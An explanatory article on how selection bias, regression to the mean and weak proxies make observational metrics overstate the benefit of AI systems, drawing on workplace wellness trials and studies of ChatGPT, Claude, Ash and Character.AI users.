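# Why observational metrics overstate whether AI systems benefit their users

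## What would it mean for an AI system to benefit its user, and how is this usually measured?

Observational metrics come from people who chose for themselves whether, and how much, to use a product. They include counts of weekly users, satisfaction ratings, survey answers about time saved, and comparisons of users with non-users. Many claims that AI systems help their users rest on these metrics, which are easy to collect and often accurate. They can still mislead about benefit, because people who take up a product and keep using it tend to differ from people who do not, and because users can rate a product highly or return to it without being better off. Workplace wellness programs, for example, looked effective by such measures until randomized trials found almost no effect on the outcomes that mattered.

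### Benefit as a comparison

A person benefits from an AI system if they fare better with it than they would have without it. The size of the benefit is the difference between those two outcomes. A student who passes an exam after revising with a chatbot for a month has gained marks from it only if she would have scored lower otherwise. If she would have got the same mark using a textbook, the chatbot did not improve her mark, though it may have saved her time, which is a different kind of benefit.

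Any claim of benefit therefore needs a named outcome and a named alternative. The alternative is needed because, as Holland (1986) wrote in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". The alternative, which researchers call the comparator, is whatever people without the AI system do or receive instead. A chatbot for low mood might work much better than no help but much worse than a human therapist.

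Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, a difficulty Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a ten-year-old spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one, then takes a test. Nobody can see the score the same child would have got on the other course.

Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would otherwise have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on can reasonably assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, as long as the light has not been flickering by itself. The other is to estimate an average effect over many people, some with the product and some without, instead of the effect on one person. Most of the usual measures of AI benefit rely on one of these ideas, and some include no comparison at all.

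### The usual measures

Usage is the simplest measure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had more than 1 billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December the figure was more than 1.2 billion a week, and more than 100 million people were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg. People who pay every month presumably expect something for their money, so the count is some evidence of benefit. But the count would be the same if all of them could have done equally well with a search engine.

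Retention, the share of users who come back, is a little more demanding. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), on a tool that uses a language model to search patient records, uses a typical definition. Three-month retention is the share of people who first used the tool in a given month that had any activity in the third month after it. If 100 clinicians start in January and 60 of them run at least one search in April, retention is 60%, even if none of them used the tool in February or March.

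Some researchers read return visits as a sign of satisfaction. *Learning from AVA* (2026) does so for an AI tool for policy and development research. It reports that 26.6% of users came back for more than one session and describes this rate as comparable to or better than industry benchmarks for productivity apps. This comparison with other apps does not show how a user's work with AVA differs from the same user's work without it.

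In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to what is useful, and said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Finishing a task is closer to benefit than a click is, but it doesn't show whether the user did better than they would have without ChatGPT. Someone who came for a cover letter and left with one might have written an equally good one alone. The statement gives no numbers on how often users succeed.

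Researchers can measure benefit by asking users to rate the system. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 139 ChatGPT users, who gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.78. People who had used it for longer were somewhat more satisfied, which the paper connects to survivorship bias because dissatisfied users are more likely to have left, making the remaining long-term users a favourable sample. Ratings that users volunteer inside a product are even sparser. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of the research assistant Asta, had thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback on fewer than 2% of reports. It instead used clicks on links as its "success proxy", a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters, partly because clicks correlated better with repeat use. The study was therefore checking one observational metric, clicks, against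 another, repeat use.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is the largest recent example of a study of reported gains. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They described what they most wanted from AI and then answered whether AI had ever taken a step towards it, and 81% said yes. Anthropic cautions that these were active users who had already found enough value to keep using AI, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. The question also sets a low bar, because a person whom AI helped once and has hindered ever since could truthfully answer yes.

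Respondents in a study like this have to imagine what would have happened without the AI. This is sometimes easy, as in Holland's light switch example. One American freelancer credited Claude with leading to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones, and without some new input the wrong diagnosis would probably have stood. Someone who feels that their working day goes faster has much less evidence of how long the work would have taken without AI. Half of the respondents raised time-saving as a benefit, while nearly a fifth raised the possibility that AI was making them lose time or simply making them busier. Anthropic announced a follow-up study on whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time.

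Before-and-after studies measure how users' scores change instead of asking them to imagine how they would have fared without the system. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. (A standard deviation, or SD, is the usual spread of scores between people and a common unit for effect sizes.) These are large changes, but the design assumes that without Ash each person's score would have stayed the same. Depression often lifts without treatment, and people may well answer an advertisement for help when they feel at their worst.

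Hull and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge that the gains may reflect spontaneous remission or a placebo effect. They respond that the gains exceed the 16% improvement found among control groups in therapy trials. This comparison is somewhat reassuring, but those control groups come from other studies, which recruited participants differently. The Ash study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up, so its average leaves out anyone who signed up but dropped out before then.

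Some studies compare users with non-users. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning*, surveyed people with chronic health conditions six months after they had registered for Ash. They compared 169 people who had used it for six or more sessions with 73 who had used it once or never. Among active users, 61.4% said their mental health had improved, against 34.3% of non-users, and 24.2% missed work or school at least monthly for mental health reasons, against 45.2%. The researchers projected savings of about $1.0 million a year for a workforce of 1,000, based on the gap in missed days.

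They also say that the groups selected themselves and that the results do not support causal conclusions. They worry about the "healthy adherer" effect, in which people who stick with a program also look after themselves in other ways. They also worry about response rates, since 4.5% of the active users who received an invitation completed the survey, compared with 0.7% of the non-users. (Two of the four authors work for the company and a third received a stipend from it.) The projected savings are correct only if the chatbot caused the whole gap in absence.

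### What the gap between users and non-users contains

*The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, shows that the difference in average outcomes between users and non-users equals the average benefit to the users plus selection bias. Selection bias is the part of the difference that would exist even if the product did nothing.

In symbols, let Y₁ be a person's outcome with the system and Y₀ the same person's outcome without it. Let D be 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and let E stand for an average over the group named after the bar. Then:

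E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The left side compares how users fare with the system to how non-users fare without it, both of which a survey can observe. The right side comes from subtracting and adding E[Y₀ | D=1], which is how the users would have fared without the system. The equation holds without any assumptions, but nobody can observe E[Y₀ | D=1].

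An invented example makes the sizes concrete. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

| | With the AI system | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 7.2 (observed) | 7.1 (never observed) |
| Non-users | never observed | 6.8 (observed) |

Users score 7.2 in the survey and non-users score 6.8, a gap of 0.4. But the users would have scored 7.1 without the product, perhaps because they are younger or have better jobs. The benefit is therefore 7.2 − 7.1 = 0.1, and the selection bias is 7.1 − 6.8 = 0.3, or three quarters of the gap. Surveying a million more people would give a very precise estimate of the gap but would not help separate the benefit from the selection bias.

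Selection bias can also make a benefit look smaller than it is. If the users had been lonelier than average to begin with and would have scored 6.5 without the system, the same gap of 0.4 would consist of a benefit of 0.7 and a selection bias of −0.3. Angrist and Pischke give a similar example from a 2005 American health survey, which asked people to rate their health on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). People who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, while everyone else averaged 2.07. The gap is more likely to arise because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill, and this kind of selection bias can completely hide a real benefit.

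### What random assignment changes

In a randomized trial, chance decides who is offered, given or denied the product, so assignment does not depend on age, income, loneliness, motivation or any trait the researchers did not record. On average, the two groups would therefore have fared equally well without the product. In the notation of *Selection Problem*, part of an online guide to data analysis, this means E[Y₀ | D=1] = E[Y₀ | D=0]. The selection term is then zero, and the observed difference estimates the benefit.

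"On average" matters here because a single trial can put more of the happier people in one group by chance. Unlike selection bias, this chance error has a known typical size, and it shrinks as the trial grows. Suppose that life satisfaction in the invented example has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.28 points, enough to hide a benefit of 0.1. With 10,000 in each group, the typical error would be about 0.03, so a trial needs to be large to detect a small benefit.

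People in trials also do not always follow their random assignment. Suppose 10,000 people are offered the system and 10,000 are not, 40% of the first group use it and nobody in the second group does, and those who use it gain 0.1 on average. The group averages will then differ by about 0.04. This difference is the effect of the offer, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. It compares everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they used the system. An employer needs this figure when deciding whether to buy the system for its staff.

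Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up, here 0.04 ÷ 0.4 = 0.1, gives the effect of use for people who used the product because of the offer. This is called the instrumental-variables estimate. Comparing only the people who took the offer with the group that had no offer would bring back selection bias, because the takers chose themselves. The estimate is valid only if the offer has no effect on people who ignore it and doesn't put anyone off using the product. It may also differ from the effect on people who would have sought the product out unprompted.

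Randomization makes the groups being compared similar, but it doesn't fix a misleading proxy for benefit. For example, before releasing an updated model, OpenAI runs A/B tests that randomly assign some users to the new version, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A well-run test of this kind avoids selection bias in who gets which version. However, it compares the new model with the previous one rather than with not using ChatGPT, and it measures approval and activity. It can show that people prefer the new version, but not whether either version makes them better off.

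## What did randomized trials of workplace wellness programs overturn?

A workplace wellness program is a set of health services that an employer offers its staff, usually a medical screening, a questionnaire about habits, and classes on topics such as exercise, smoking and stress. Employers hope that healthier staff will need less medical care and miss fewer days of work. This could save employers a lot of money in the United States, where many of them help pay for their workers' health insurance, and for years the published evidence suggested that the programs did save money.

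### The case for wellness programs in 2010

In *Workplace Wellness Programs Can Generate Savings*, Baicker, Cutler and Song (2010) pooled the results of 36 studies and reported that for every dollar spent on a program, medical costs fell by about $3.27 and absenteeism costs by about $2.73. Both figures are averages of the individual studies' returns. Dividing the average medical saving ($358 per employee per year) by the average program cost ($144) gives about $2.50 per dollar, which would still be an excellent return.

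All 36 studies had a comparison group, but employees had almost always chosen whether to take part, and Baicker and colleagues called selection bias a major concern. They also warned that the firms expecting the largest savings were probably the most likely to start a program, and that studies with favorable results may have been easier to publish. As a check, they looked separately at the nine studies of medical costs that either randomized employees or matched participants with similar non-participants. The average return in those studies was $3.36, slightly higher than the overall figure. However, the matching typically used only age and sex, so participants may still have cared much more about their health than the non-participants they were matched with.

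Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, write that the workplace wellness industry's revenue more than tripled after 2010, to $8 billion, and that its programs came to cover over 50 million American workers. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, let employers offer rewards for participation worth up to 30% of the cost of health insurance.

Baicker and Song were not satisfied with the evidence they had summarized, so they ran a randomized trial. According to Harvard Gazette's *Workplace wellness programs yield unimpressive results in short term* (2019), they were concerned about two kinds of self-selection. Firms that start a program may already employ more health-conscious people, and the employees who join may differ from those at the same firm who don't.

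### The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study

Another trial, at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, is especially useful here because Jones and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had never randomized anyone. They designed a program called iThrive to resemble what large employers typically offer. In July 2016 they invited 12,459 employees to fill in a 15-minute survey in return for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did so. They then randomly assigned 3,300 of these respondents to receive an offer to join iThrive and the other 1,534 to a control group that could not join.

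The program began with a screening of measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol, followed by an online questionnaire about health habits. People who finished both could sign up for activities, including tai chi, weight management, help quitting smoking and a course on financial wellness. They could attend during paid work time, and a further random draw set their reward for completing everything in the first year, from $50 to $350. Of the 3,300 people offered the program, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire, 27% finished an activity in the autumn and 22% finished one in the spring. Most employers with such programs get less participation than this.

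The researchers had data that did not depend on what people told them: insurance claims for about two thirds of the employees, university records of pay, promotion and sick leave, card swipes at the campus gyms, and the published results of a local running event. They also publicly registered their outcomes and methods in advance.

After one year, the researchers compared everyone who had received the offer with everyone who had not, on 42 outcomes. For 40 of them, including every measure of medical spending, productivity and health behaviour, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two exceptions came from survey answers. People with the offer were 3.9 percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and 5.7 points more likely to say management prioritised health and safety. Both results survived a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because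 42 tests would produce about two false positives on average. The difference in views of management faded the following year.

iThrive ran for two years, and the researchers followed medical spending and employment records for 30 months. They still found no significant effect on spending, sick leave, promotion or gym visits.

Clinicians also measured employees directly. *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs, and Medical Use* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports no significant effect on weight, blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar after 24 months. Systolic blood pressure averaged 122.3 in the group offered the program and 122.4 in the control group. Only about 36% of each group came to the final screening, which weakens the evidence, although attendees in the two groups had similar characteristics at the start.

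Employees' beliefs about their own health did improve. Those offered the program rated their chances of having high cholesterol, high blood pressure, raised blood sugar or obesity slightly lower, by an average of 0.07 standard deviations across the four. They were also more likely to say they had a primary care physician (92% against 86%), which could matter for their health later. But clinicians measured no corresponding improvement, a result Reif and colleagues describe as a mismatch between perceptions and physical measures.

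### Who took part

In the 13 months before iThrive began, employees who later completed the screening and questionnaire spent $1,384 a year less on medical care than those who did not, a gap of about a quarter of average spending. They also visited the campus gyms about two more days a year and were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have entered the running event, which 11.8% of the whole group had entered. The program could not have caused these differences because it had not yet started.

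The direction of selection varied by measure. Participants had taken slightly more sick leave before the program and were less likely to work more than 50 hours a week, so on those measures a comparison of participants with non-participants would have been biased against the program. Participants were also less likely than non-participants to have very high medical bills, but less likely to have no bills. The program seems to have appealed most to people who saw a doctor occasionally.

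An employer could profit from a wellness program without making anybody healthier, because its average medical costs fall if the program attracts and keeps people whose costs are low. Jones and colleagues calculated that raising the share of such people in the workforce by 4.3 percentage points would pay for the whole program. They found no sign over 30 months that iThrive helped the university keep staff, and they could not study recruitment.

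### Two estimates from the same data

If the university had offered iThrive to everybody, there would have been no control group, and an analyst could only have compared employees who took part with those who did not. Jones and colleagues ran this analysis on just the 3,300 people who were offered the program, then compared the result with the randomized one.

In the first year, participants spent $137.3 a month less on medical care than non-participants. To adjust for selection, as a careful analyst would, the researchers let an algorithm choose control variables from a large set that included earlier medical spending, pay, age, dozens of survey answers about health and work, and combinations of these. The gap shrank to $103.8 a month, or about $1,250 a year for each participant. The program cost $271 per participant, so an analyst relying on this estimate would have reported a return of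 more than four dollars for every dollar spent.

Average spending was $580 a month among employees randomly offered the program and $569 in the control group, a difference of $10.8 (the averages are rounded). Dividing this difference by the 56% take-up gives the effect of using the program, about $19 a month. The published estimate is $17.7, which implies that take-up was nearer 61% among the employees with insurance claims. Adding control variables raises the estimate to $52.3, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of $59.4.

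These positive estimates are smaller than their standard errors, so they don't show that iThrive made people spend more, but they don't support a saving of $103.8 either. The table gives the same comparison for several outcomes, all with control variables and with standard errors in brackets.

| First-year outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Randomized effect of use |
|---|---|---|
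| Medical spending, dollars a month | −103.8 (61.9) | +52.3 (59.4) |
| Campus gym visits, days a year | +2.16 (0.43) | +0.76 (0.66) |
| Entered the running event, percentage points | +2.4 (0.6) | −1.1 (1.1) |
| Left the university, percentage points | −6.3 (1.1) | −2.3 (1.7) |
| Sick leave, days a year | −0.07 (0.25) | +0.22 (0.34) |

The observational analysis alone would have led to confident claims about the middle three rows. Participants went to the gym more, entered more races and were much less likely to leave their jobs, and these gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. The randomized estimates are all smaller or point the other way, and none is clearly different from zero. Control variables had already removed a good deal of the selection bias from the observational estimates, since the gaps before adjustment were 3.5 days for gym visits and 5.9 points for races. But much of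 the bias remained, even with these detailed records. For sick leave, neither method found a difference.

The spending result is weaker than it first appears. The 99% confidence interval around the randomized estimate (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, by a strict standard) extends down to about −$101, so the observational estimate of −$103.8 falls outside it by only $3. This comparison also treats the observational estimate as exact, although it too has a large chance error. If the two errors are roughly independent, the $156 gap between the estimates is about 1.8 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

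The running event gives firmer evidence, because the gap between the two estimates is about 2.8 times its standard error. Gym visits are another borderline case. Jones and colleagues report that the observational figure is just inside the 95% interval of the randomized one, but it falls just outside when calculated from their rounded numbers. Unlike their main analyses, none of these comparisons were planned in advance, so a sceptic could reasonably give them less weight. Still, the comparisons suggest the bias that would be expected from the earlier medical bills, gym visits and race entries.

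### How much the trial could rule out

Jones and colleagues collected 112 estimates from earlier studies of how wellness programs affect medical spending and absence. They found that 94 of them (84%) lay outside the 95% confidence intervals from their own randomized trial, including 78% of the spending estimates and 89% of the absence estimates. But their observational estimate for spending was in line with earlier observational studies, so there is little reason to think that the Illinois employees were unusual.

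The lack of a significant effect on medical spending does not rule out savings. With the most extreme bills capped, because they make average spending very noisy, the 95% interval for the effect of offering the program ran from a saving of $21 a month to an increase of $55. A saving of $21 a month is about $250 a year, and the program's first year cost about $152 per person offered it, not counting paid time off. The data are therefore compatible with a program that returned about $1.70 in medical savings per dollar spent, and equally with one that saved nothing. They are not compatible with a return of $3.27, even at the 99% level.

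Selection bias cannot be the only reason earlier results looked better. Twenty-two of the earlier estimates came from randomized trials, and 21 of those also fell outside the Illinois intervals. Jones and colleagues suggest publication bias as an explanation. A small trial has a large chance error, so it needs a large estimated saving to reach statistical significance. If trials that miss this threshold tend to stay unpublished, the published ones will exaggerate the savings even though each was properly randomized.

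The researchers applied a statistical model of publication to the 40 earlier studies for which they could find a standard error. They estimated that a non-significant result was only about a third as likely to be published as a significant one. After they corrected for this, the average effect still pointed towards savings but was no longer clearly different from zero.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Baxter and colleagues had already found that wellness programs lost money in randomized trials, according to *Workplace Wellness Shows No Savings*, an opinion piece critical of the industry published by Insurance Thought Leadership.

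### A trial that randomized whole worksites

Baicker and Song ran their trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of warehouse stores. They randomized worksites instead of individuals, partly because a program may work by changing the culture of a workplace. If colleagues pick up each other's habits, then a control group in the same building may benefit too, and the measured effect will be too small. (This was probably a minor problem in Illinois, where only 3% of the control group said that they had talked about iThrive with coworkers.)

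Song and Baicker's *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) reports results after 18 months. Twenty worksites with 4,037 employees received the program, and 140 worksites with 28,937 employees did not. Registered dietitians taught eight modules on topics such as nutrition, physical activity and stress. At the worksites with the program, 69.8% of employees who answered the survey said they exercised regularly, compared with 61.9% at the control sites, and 69.2% said they were actively managing their weight, compared with 54.7%.

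None of the other outcomes changed significantly. These included 27 other self-reported measures, 10 clinical measures such as cholesterol and body mass index, and 38 measures of medical spending and use of medical care, as well as absence from work, job tenure and job performance.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the program sites had keener exercisers to begin with. The employees may have exercised more, but too little or too recently to change their weight or blood pressure. They may also have learned which answers sound healthy. Fewer than half of the employees took part in the surveys and screenings, so those who did may not be typical. The trial data can't show which explanation is right, but an evaluator with only the survey would have reported two clear successes.

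According to WJCT's public radio report *How Well Do Workplace Wellness Programs Work?*, about 35% of eligible employees completed at least one module. Comparing whole worksites would therefore dilute any effect on participants to about a third of its size, so the trial could have missed a small benefit to them.

The trial continued for three years. *Impact of Workplace Wellness on Health, Health Care, and Employment Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) describes the longer version, which had 12 modules, 25 treated worksites and more than 50,000 employees in total. The improvements in health behaviour after three years were similar to those at 18 months, according to a passage of the final paper quoted in *Health Affairs Kills Wellness Dead* (2021), a post on They Said What?, a blog hostile to the wellness industry. Clinical measures, spending and employment outcomes still showed no significant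 difference.

Baicker and Song wrote in the Washington Post that employees seemed to value the programs, and that the programs might be worth having for an employer who wants to offer a benefit that workers like. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes their view in *Study Stokes Fresh Scrutiny of Wellness Programs' Value* (2021). But Baicker and Song called the evidence so far "underwhelming" for saving money or improving chronic conditions.

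### Objections to the trials

Critics replied that disappointing results from two programs do not show that all wellness programs fail. Pesis-Katz and colleagues made this point about the Illinois study and cited an observational study in which participants in a wellness program had better cardiovascular health. Reif, Jones and Molitor (2020), in *The Value of Randomization for Evaluating Employee Wellness Programs*, agree that a different program could produce different results. But they do not accept the observational study as evidence of this, because their own data had shown that such comparisons can mislead.

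This seems right for ordinary employers, because the two trials tested fairly typical programs, one on university staff and one on shop workers. They are much weaker evidence about unusual or intensive programs. *Effectiveness and Cost-benefit Evaluation of a Comprehensive Workers' Health Surveillance Program* describes a randomized trial of a rather different program, with 305 workers at a Dutch meat processing company. Sickness absence, work ability and productivity were all better without the program, but the trial was small, and its design made it hard to adjust for other changes over time.

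Some critics thought the trials were too short, since better habits may take many years to prevent a heart attack. Reif, Jones and Molitor replied that they were still collecting data. The objection is a stronger defense of the programs than of the earlier evidence for them, because the studies in the 2010 meta-analysis weren't long either, averaging three years for medical costs and two for absence. When Jones and colleagues looked only at earlier studies of 12 months or less, 39 of 47 estimates still fell outside their own trial's confidence intervals.

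Another critic, Raymond, asked why the Illinois researchers had not reported employees' blood pressure and other measurements from before the program. The researchers answered that the first screening was part of the program, so the control group never had one. Because employees were randomly assigned, the missing measurements are a less serious problem than they would be in an observational study.

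Some people may have benefited even though the average barely changed. This is the hardest objection to dismiss, and Jones and colleagues accept that it is possible. Reif, Chan and colleagues looked for differences by sex, age, race, type of job and salary and found few that lasted, but they did not report separate results for people who were already ill. Jones and colleagues suggest that those with most to gain, such as smokers and people with high medical costs, may have declined to join even when offered money. The effect of use does not cover these people because it describes only those whom the offer persuaded to join.

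SHRM cites two sources as evidence that help for people with chronic conditions can work. One is a British trial of an intensive diet for early diabetes, in which 53 of 143 participants were in remission after two years. The other is a 2014 RAND report on PepsiCo's program, which concluded that managing chronic disease could significantly lower an employer's health costs, while encouraging healthier lifestyles might not. The diabetes treatment replaced people's whole diet under the supervision of a nurse or dietitian, so it was very different from a lunchtime wellness class. But it shows that a targeted program can produce large gains even when a general one has poor average results.

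### Evidence since 2024

More recently, Fleming (2024), in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, analysed a British survey of 46,336 workers in 233 organisations. He compared people who had taken part in resilience training, mindfulness sessions, wellbeing apps and similar schemes with colleagues who had not. Participants were no better off across several measures of wellbeing, an unusual result for an observational comparison.

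This result does not count as a third negative trial, because a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the training helped. People may sign up for stress management because they are stressed, in which case equal scores could hide a benefit. If participants were instead the sort of people who look after themselves, as in Illinois, equal scores could mean that the training did nothing or even did harm.

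In an earlier version of the work, *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (2023), Fleming calls the results correlational and describes them as a supplement to experiments. He is bolder in a press release, *Study finds no evidence that individual-level mental health interventions improve employees' well-being* (2024), saying that "the lack of any benefit" shows that employers need to be more ambitious. The survey has the advantage of covering hundreds of workplaces, while most trials cover one employer. It makes large benefits across all of these schemes less plausible, but it can't rule out modest ones.

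Researchers still publish wellness studies with no comparison group. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* (2026) reports that health care workers in the United Arab Emirates lost weight and became fitter over a 90-day program. It describes the data as preliminary and recommends randomized trials to confirm them, but also suggests that employers and regulators could pilot and expand such programs.

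### What carries over to AI

We can't infer from iThrive's lack of a detectable effect how much AI systems benefit their users. iThrive consisted of a yearly screening, a questionnaire and a few classes, and to save money it had to change people's habits, then their health, and then their medical bills. An AI system can act much more directly. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a report may finish it sooner the same day, and many people use these systems every day.

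The size and direction of the bias do not generalize either, because they depend on who signs up and which outcome is measured. In the Illinois study, participants had lower medical spending than their colleagues before the program began, but took slightly more sick leave. Users of a mental health chatbot might be unusually motivated or unusually distressed, and their employer would have to find out which.

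The Illinois trial's lesson for studies of AI products is that a careful comparison of users with non-users can be wrong without any visible sign. Jones and colleagues had thousands of employees and detailed records of their earlier behaviour, and their observational results looked normal because they matched the published literature. They could detect the problem only because they also had a randomized control group. Studies of AI products often have much less data. For example, the comparison of users and non-users of the chatbot Ash rested on 242 survey responses. The Illinois results do not show that Ash's projected savings are wrong, and sick leave was one of the outcomes on which the observational and randomized results agreed, but they are a good reason not to take the projection at face value.

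The trials also show that a proxy can improve under random assignment while the outcome it stands for does not. In Illinois, employees became more optimistic about their health, and at BJ's, more employees said they exercised, but clinical measurements stayed the same. A randomized trial in which chatbot users report feeling more productive would likewise need a separate measure of their work.

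## Who chooses to use AI, and which way does that bias the comparison?

By the time anyone measures how AI has affected people, those people have already decided whether to use it, when to start, how much to use it and whether to continue. Each decision can make a product look better or worse than it is, depending on the reasons for it. Someone who starts using a chatbot because he has a well-paid job and likes new technology will probably score well in a wellbeing survey whatever the chatbot does for him, while someone who starts in the month after a divorce will probably score badly.

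### Who starts

Comparisons of AI users with other people have given different results. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 for *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), and about 70% said their lives were going well or very well. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, this is close to the figure for the general public in the international World Values Survey. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) contrasts this with a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression.

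Both results could be accurate, since they cover different people and different outcomes, but neither shows how AI affected its users. Claude users may earn more than average, in which case they would probably have been more satisfied than the general public even without Claude, and an equal score could hide a harm. Depressed people may turn to AI for advice or company, which would make daily users look worse off even if AI was helping them.

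The second kind of selection is a particular worry with companion chatbots. On Character.AI, people chat with invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it. People who gave companionship as their main reason scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing than those who came for entertainment, productivity or curiosity. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot.

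People with smaller social networks were also more likely to come for companionship. They would probably have been lonelier than average even without Character.AI, so the people seeking companionship would have scored lower even if the chatbots had no effect. In this case selection makes the product look harmful, and it could even hide a benefit if the chatbots made lonely people a little less lonely but still lonelier than everyone else.

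However, the survey doesn't show that small networks explain the whole gap. Network size and five other characteristics, including age and relationship status, together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship as their main reason. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people with partners, the opposite of what we would expect if loneliness alone explained their choice. A recent breakup or a spell of depression might matter more, and network size is a poor measure of either.

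The result also depends on how researchers divide up the users. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51.0% described their relationship with the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "companion". Across all users, more intense use went with higher wellbeing, so an analyst who looked only at intensity might have concluded that Character.AI was good for people. Looking only at companionship might have led to the opposite conclusion.

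### When they start

People often look for help when things are unusually bad. A student signs up for an AI tutor after failing a test, or someone downloads a mental health app during a terrible week. Things would often have improved anyway, because very bad periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose that a questionnaire measures distress, that the population averages 10 points, and that people start using an app when they score 18. Suppose also that the correlation between one measurement and the next is 0.6. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the first score predicts the second perfectly, and a correlation of 0 that it does not help at all.) If the average and spread of scores in the population stay the same, the best prediction of the next score is:

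expected next score = population average + correlation × (first score − population average)

= 10 + 0.6 × (18 − 10) = 14.8

The users' distress will fall by 3.2 points on average even if the app does nothing, because a score reflects both a person's usual distress and whatever is going on that week. Some people who score 18 always feel that bad, but many others usually score 14 or 15 and are having a bad week, which has often passed by the next measurement.

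The same useless app can look helpful or harmful depending on the comparison.

| | When the users start | At the next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| App users | 18 | 14.8 |
| General population | 10 | 10 |

In a before-and-after study, the app would appear to reduce distress by 3.2 points. A survey at the second measurement would find users 4.8 points more distressed than the general population, and a careless reader might blame the app. Tracking the general population over the same period would not correct the before-and-after result, because the population's average stays at 10 and the app would still appear to account for the whole 3.2 points. A fair comparison needs people who also scored 18 but did not get the app.

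How far the score falls depends on how stable the scores are. With a correlation of 0.8 the expected next score would be 16.4, and with a correlation of 0.4 it would be 13.2. Scores taken a year apart usually correlate less than scores taken a week apart, so a longer study may show more improvement for this reason alone. Scores would regress much less if people started using AI because of long-standing distress rather than a bad week.

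Regression to the mean could explain part of the result in the before-and-after study of the chatbot Ash, which enrolled people with at least moderate depression or anxiety and found that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations. In the invented example, a fall of 3.2 points would be 0.64 standard deviations if the standard deviation were 5 points. A product with no effect could therefore produce a fall that looks impressive, but the example's correlation is made up, so it can't show how much of Ash's result was regression to the mean.

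Timing can also make a product look worse than it is. If people started using a goal-planning app when they felt unusually well, with a distress score of 6, their expected next score would be 7.6. They would seem to have got worse after starting, even if the app had no effect.

### Who uses it most

People who have an AI product choose how much to use it, and that choice often depends on how they are doing. If they chat more when they feel low, heavy users will look worse off than light users even if chatting helps. But if people with interesting, well-paid work find more uses for AI, heavy users will look better off even if it does nothing for them. People may also use a product heavily because it works unusually well for them. Those users do benefit, but light users should not expect to gain as much by using it more.

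In its study, Anthropic tested whether the amount people use Claude correlates with their wellbeing. It asked 2,192 participants about their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships, then matched the answers with records of their Claude use. On the main chat product, minutes spent, days active, number of conversations and how long people had been users had almost no correlation with any of the four measures, 虎嗅网 reports. Even the heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have noticeably lower wellbeing, but these groups contained at most about 110 and 22 people.

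Wellbeing was more closely related to what Anthropic calls intentionality, meaning how deliberately people use AI and how much they feel in control of it. In March, 86% said that using AI was a considered choice, 76% that they controlled how often and how much they used it, and 69% that they could easily go a day without it. But 38% said they sometimes used it out of habit. People with higher intentionality scored higher on all four measures, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for felt capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.36 means that one measure accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other, and a correlation of 0.17 means about 3%.

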